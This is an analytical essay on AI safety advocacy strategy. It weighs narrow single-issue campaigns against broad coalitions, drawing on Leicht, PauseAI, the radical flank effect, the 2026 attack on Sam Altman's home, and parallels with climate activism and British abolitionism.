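Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow organisations, each of which can honestly speak for one group of people. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by backing legislation on child sexual abuse material. Others might represent workers, or artists worried about copyright. They could work together on a particular vote and then separate. A popular cause can't easily take over a single-issue group, and one group's mistakes would do less damage to the rest.

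In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht suggests that campaigners seek public attention for some AI issues but not others. He thinks large-scale redistribution to workers would never pass without public pressure, so campaigners should prepare good proposals for when jobs dominate politics. Frontier safety rules and treaties need precision, so he would keep them out of the headlines while experts, officials and companies work out a compromise. He admits that this delays the public's say, which troubles him, but replies that elected representatives may try to solve a problem before voters judge the result. McCoy calls this outlook a kind of "anti-politics". The events of summer 2026 put frontier safety in the headlines anyway.

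One part of the plan conflicts with Leicht's own warning about bought support. He says that controversy spreads less easily when organisations "aren't identifiable as primarily safety-focused". But if safety donors funded a youth group mainly for that reason, and journalists found out, the group would look just as artificial as the movement he opposes. The plan works only where members care most about the issue their group publicly campaigns on.

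Loss of control has no natural constituency, since no town, trade or age group suffers from it first. PauseAI tries to create one. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, argue that a civic movement centred on existential risk is neglected and could make government action more likely to succeed. They propose a mass movement with a single concern, so people who want public pressure don't have to choose a broad agenda. The difficulty is recruitment, since PauseAI's protests have been small.

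A narrow campaign can produce a broad law. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to Molly Russell, a British girl who died after Instagram showed her harmful material. Her father's campaign helped lead to the Online Safety Act, which gives a regulator continuing powers over many kinds of platform and content. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament refused and the government has since strengthened it. The paper attributes the Act's survival to cross-party support for protecting children. But the harms the Act covers all involve what people see and do online, so its growth doesn't show that a child-safety law would expand to cover AI systems that evade their developers.

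### Other AI harms and other politics

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) argues against taking up politics that has nothing to do with AI, not against all broadening. It imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress, then spends her spare time posting about zoning reform. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to doubt her warning about the asteroid.

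The essay divides politics into the "load-bearing" kind, which a movement needs for its central aim, and "hobby politics". It counts treaties and rules on computing power as load-bearing, and opinions on immigration or the Middle East as hobbies, each of which reduces credibility with people who don't already agree. It therefore recommends that organisations take no position on unrelated matters, that people in public roles keep quiet about their other causes, and that the movement cultivate supporters in both parties.

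A demand about jobs could fall on either side of this line. If a safety bill can't pass without the unions' support, a clause on retraining is necessary. If safety advocates add the clause only to seem sympathetic, it is closer to a side issue. In the comments, the essayist is wary of joining the political left because much of it concentrates on everyday harms or thinks that AI doesn't work. That is a doubt about particular allies and doesn't follow from the asteroid analogy.

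The essay does not measure how much support a campaign loses through hobby politics. Some of its readers reject the distinction between AI risk and other political problems, because they think both come from the same failure to coordinate. The advice suits an organisation that needs votes from both parties, but it suits a civil rights group badly because the group's members joined to pursue several causes at once.

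### Alliances that rest on one word

Incompletely theorised agreements unite people who support the same action for different reasons. By contrast, the AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliances" in 2023 for alliances whose members use the same word for different actions.

"Pause" is the clearest example. In a 2026 interview with ChinaTalk, Leicht said that if unemployment reached 10%, voters would want companies to stop deploying AI but would care much less about stopping its development. People who fear loss of control worry most about development. Suppose a union and a safety group campaign together for "a pause", and Congress responds by banning AI agents from offices. The union gets what it wanted, but AI companies can now use their spare computing power to build stronger models internally, so the safety group has helped pass a law that brings loss of control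 closer.

The word "existential" has a similar problem. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre bill, Sanders spoke at length about human extinction. Ocasio-Cortez used "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement, according to Transformer. Sanders is 85 and Ocasio-Cortez may inherit many of his supporters, so it matters which meaning those supporters have learned.

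Vague wording helps groups start working together before they have settled everything. It becomes riskier as a bill approaches a vote, when someone has to specify what must stop, who must stop it and when it may start again. Allies who define these terms before collecting signatures will lose some signatories, but they will also find out early which partners wanted a different law.

### Being open about motives

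A group that talks about jobs while mainly fearing extinction isn't lying, as long as it believes job losses are a serious problem, but it misleads people if it hides what it will do with their support. A useful test is whether a new member who read the group's internal plans would feel tricked.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to unions, churches and town halls to build a coalition against concentrated power, even where people oppose it for different reasons. It also says safety advocates should be open about their agenda, which it describes as the well-being of humanity and all sentient life. A union member can then decide whether to work with them.

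Secrecy can break up an alliance even when its members like the policy. Transformer reports that some child-safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition in spring 2026 after learning that OpenAI was funding it. Parents might react the same way if they discovered that the real purpose of a campaign about chatbots was to recruit support for people worried about superintelligence.

One counterexample is from 1806, when British opponents of the slave trade promoted a bill to stop British traders from supplying foreign colonies. They presented it as a measure of war against France and said little about abolition. The bill passed and ended a large part of the trade. But these politicians had been famous abolitionists for almost twenty years, so anyone could have worked out their motives. The motives of a new AI group with anonymous donors would be harder to work out, which puts it in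 a weaker position to use the same approach.

### Do radicals help moderates?

The "radical flank effect" is the influence that a movement's most extreme members have on support for its moderates. Extremists can make moderates look reasonable, or they can discredit the whole movement. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside donations to moderate American civil rights organisations had risen as Black militancy grew in the 1960s, and he concluded that the militants had mostly helped the moderates.

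Later experiments narrowed the claim. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described fictional animal rights and climate groups to about 2,800 people. Participants became more supportive of a moderate faction when another faction used radical tactics, but not when the other faction had only a radical agenda.

Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports a survey of the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. Support for more moderate climate organisations had risen, but the survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate conference opened that same week. The Lab also found signs of polarisation, and warned that the effect may depend on a large movement in which people can easily tell radicals from moderates.

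Campaigners for an AI pause can take little encouragement from this evidence. Most of them combine a radical agenda with lawful tactics, and in the experiments a radical agenda did not help moderates. Leicht adds that the effect requires moderates who want a milder version of the same thing. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman denounced the data-centre moratorium within hours. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that the campaign also spreads awareness of the danger, which could later win support for other measures, such as controls built into AI chips. That may be right, but nobody seems to have tested it.

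### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. Within two days, police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's home, but they reportedly had no connection with the man.

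Leicht had warned that the public would blame all of AI safety for the worst act of anyone linked to it. Messages on an open server are a very weak link, but the public may still assign blame unfairly. Research from Spain suggests the danger is real. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were conducting a survey when rioting broke out in Barcelona in 2016, and support for the 15-M protest movement then fell by about 12 percentage points.

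No comparable survey seems to exist for the attack on Altman's home. Five months later, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so the attack didn't deter all politicians from taking up the subject. Safety groups may still have lost some support because of it, and later events may have hidden the loss.

The attack doesn't clearly support either a broad campaign or a narrow one. Transformer suggests that the safety community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. But the suspect had spent time around a group that offered lawful ways to campaign. Many of those who cheered the attack online came from outside AI safety and seemed angry at rich executives, and a broader movement would recruit more people like them.

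Organisations have more control over their own rules and language. PauseAI forbids its members any illegal activity. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

### Climate change and the slave trade

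Climate campaigners had a message that concerned everyone, but American opinion on climate change still split by party. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives three reasons for the split. Fossil fuel companies had a lot to lose and paid to make the issue look left-wing. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled policies the left already wanted. And activists took positions on too many other causes, which confirmed conservatives' suspicions.

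The timing supports the first two reasons better than the third. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright analysed Gallup polls and found that in the late 1990s Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that global warming had begun. By 2008 the gap was more than 30 percentage points. The school strikes and the Green New Deal came a decade later. Activists' other causes may have widened the division, but they probably didn't start it. So even a narrow AI campaign could become partisan, because its remedies also threaten a rich industry.

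The Green New Deal shows what a campaign with many demands can gain and lose. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced it in 2019 as a resolution that joined clean energy to guaranteed jobs, housing and health care. Abel Gustafson and colleagues found that 64% of Republican voters liked a short description of the idea in December 2018, before most people had heard of it. By April 2019 only 44% did. The resolution failed in the Senate with no votes in favour, as most Democrats voted "present". It still helped make climate a priority for Democrats, who passed a large package of clean-energy subsidies in 2022 with no Republican votes. In 2025 Republicans ended many of those subsidies early.

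Transformer reports that Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of British abolitionism. The campaigners who formed a committee in 1787 opposed slavery itself, but decided to demand only an end to the slave trade, which former slaves, religious leaders, lawyers and members of Parliament could all support. They combined lobbying with mass petitions and won in 1807. The terrible drawback of the narrow demand was that slavery continued in Britain's colonies for about three more decades. The campaign also took twenty years, which will seem too long to anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

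The abolitionists brought a broad range of supporters together behind one narrow demand, while the Green New Deal had both broad support and a broad set of demands. Two campaigns from different centuries can't settle which approach is better. Cathy Rogers of the Social Change Lab says that climate groups disagree about a great deal but share the goal of limiting warming, and she wonders whether AI campaigners could ever agree on a shared goal of their own.

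### When each strategy is likely to work

A broad alliance is most likely to succeed when it is trying to block a measure or defend an existing law. Its members should agree in advance how to respond if opponents offer one of them a separate deal, as Senator Cruz did during the fight over state AI laws.

Broadening a campaign is riskier when the aim is a new law. A broad campaign is most likely to succeed if one written demand helps every partner, the partners can reach both political parties, and the weakest partner has something the others need. Safety advocates can offer technical knowledge and, increasingly, money. Their essential clause is unlikely to be added later if it isn't in the first draft.

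A narrow campaign suits rules that work only if the details are right, such as what a safety test must measure. It works best when a few officials can adopt the rule and already trust the experts who propose it. It also suits causes with committed supporters of their own, such as protecting children. It is likely to fail when a wealthy industry objects and few voters would notice the defeat.

These conditions can change within weeks. After an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face, unions and parents may take an interest in a technical rule that only specialists had cared about. A group that has already drafted the rule can then seek broad support without rewriting it to meet new supporters' other demands.

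Whether a campaign should take up unrelated causes depends on who its members are and whose support it needs. A union that speaks out on housing is doing what many of its members expect, but a group that needs senators from both parties to ratify an AI treaty could lose one party's votes by doing the same.
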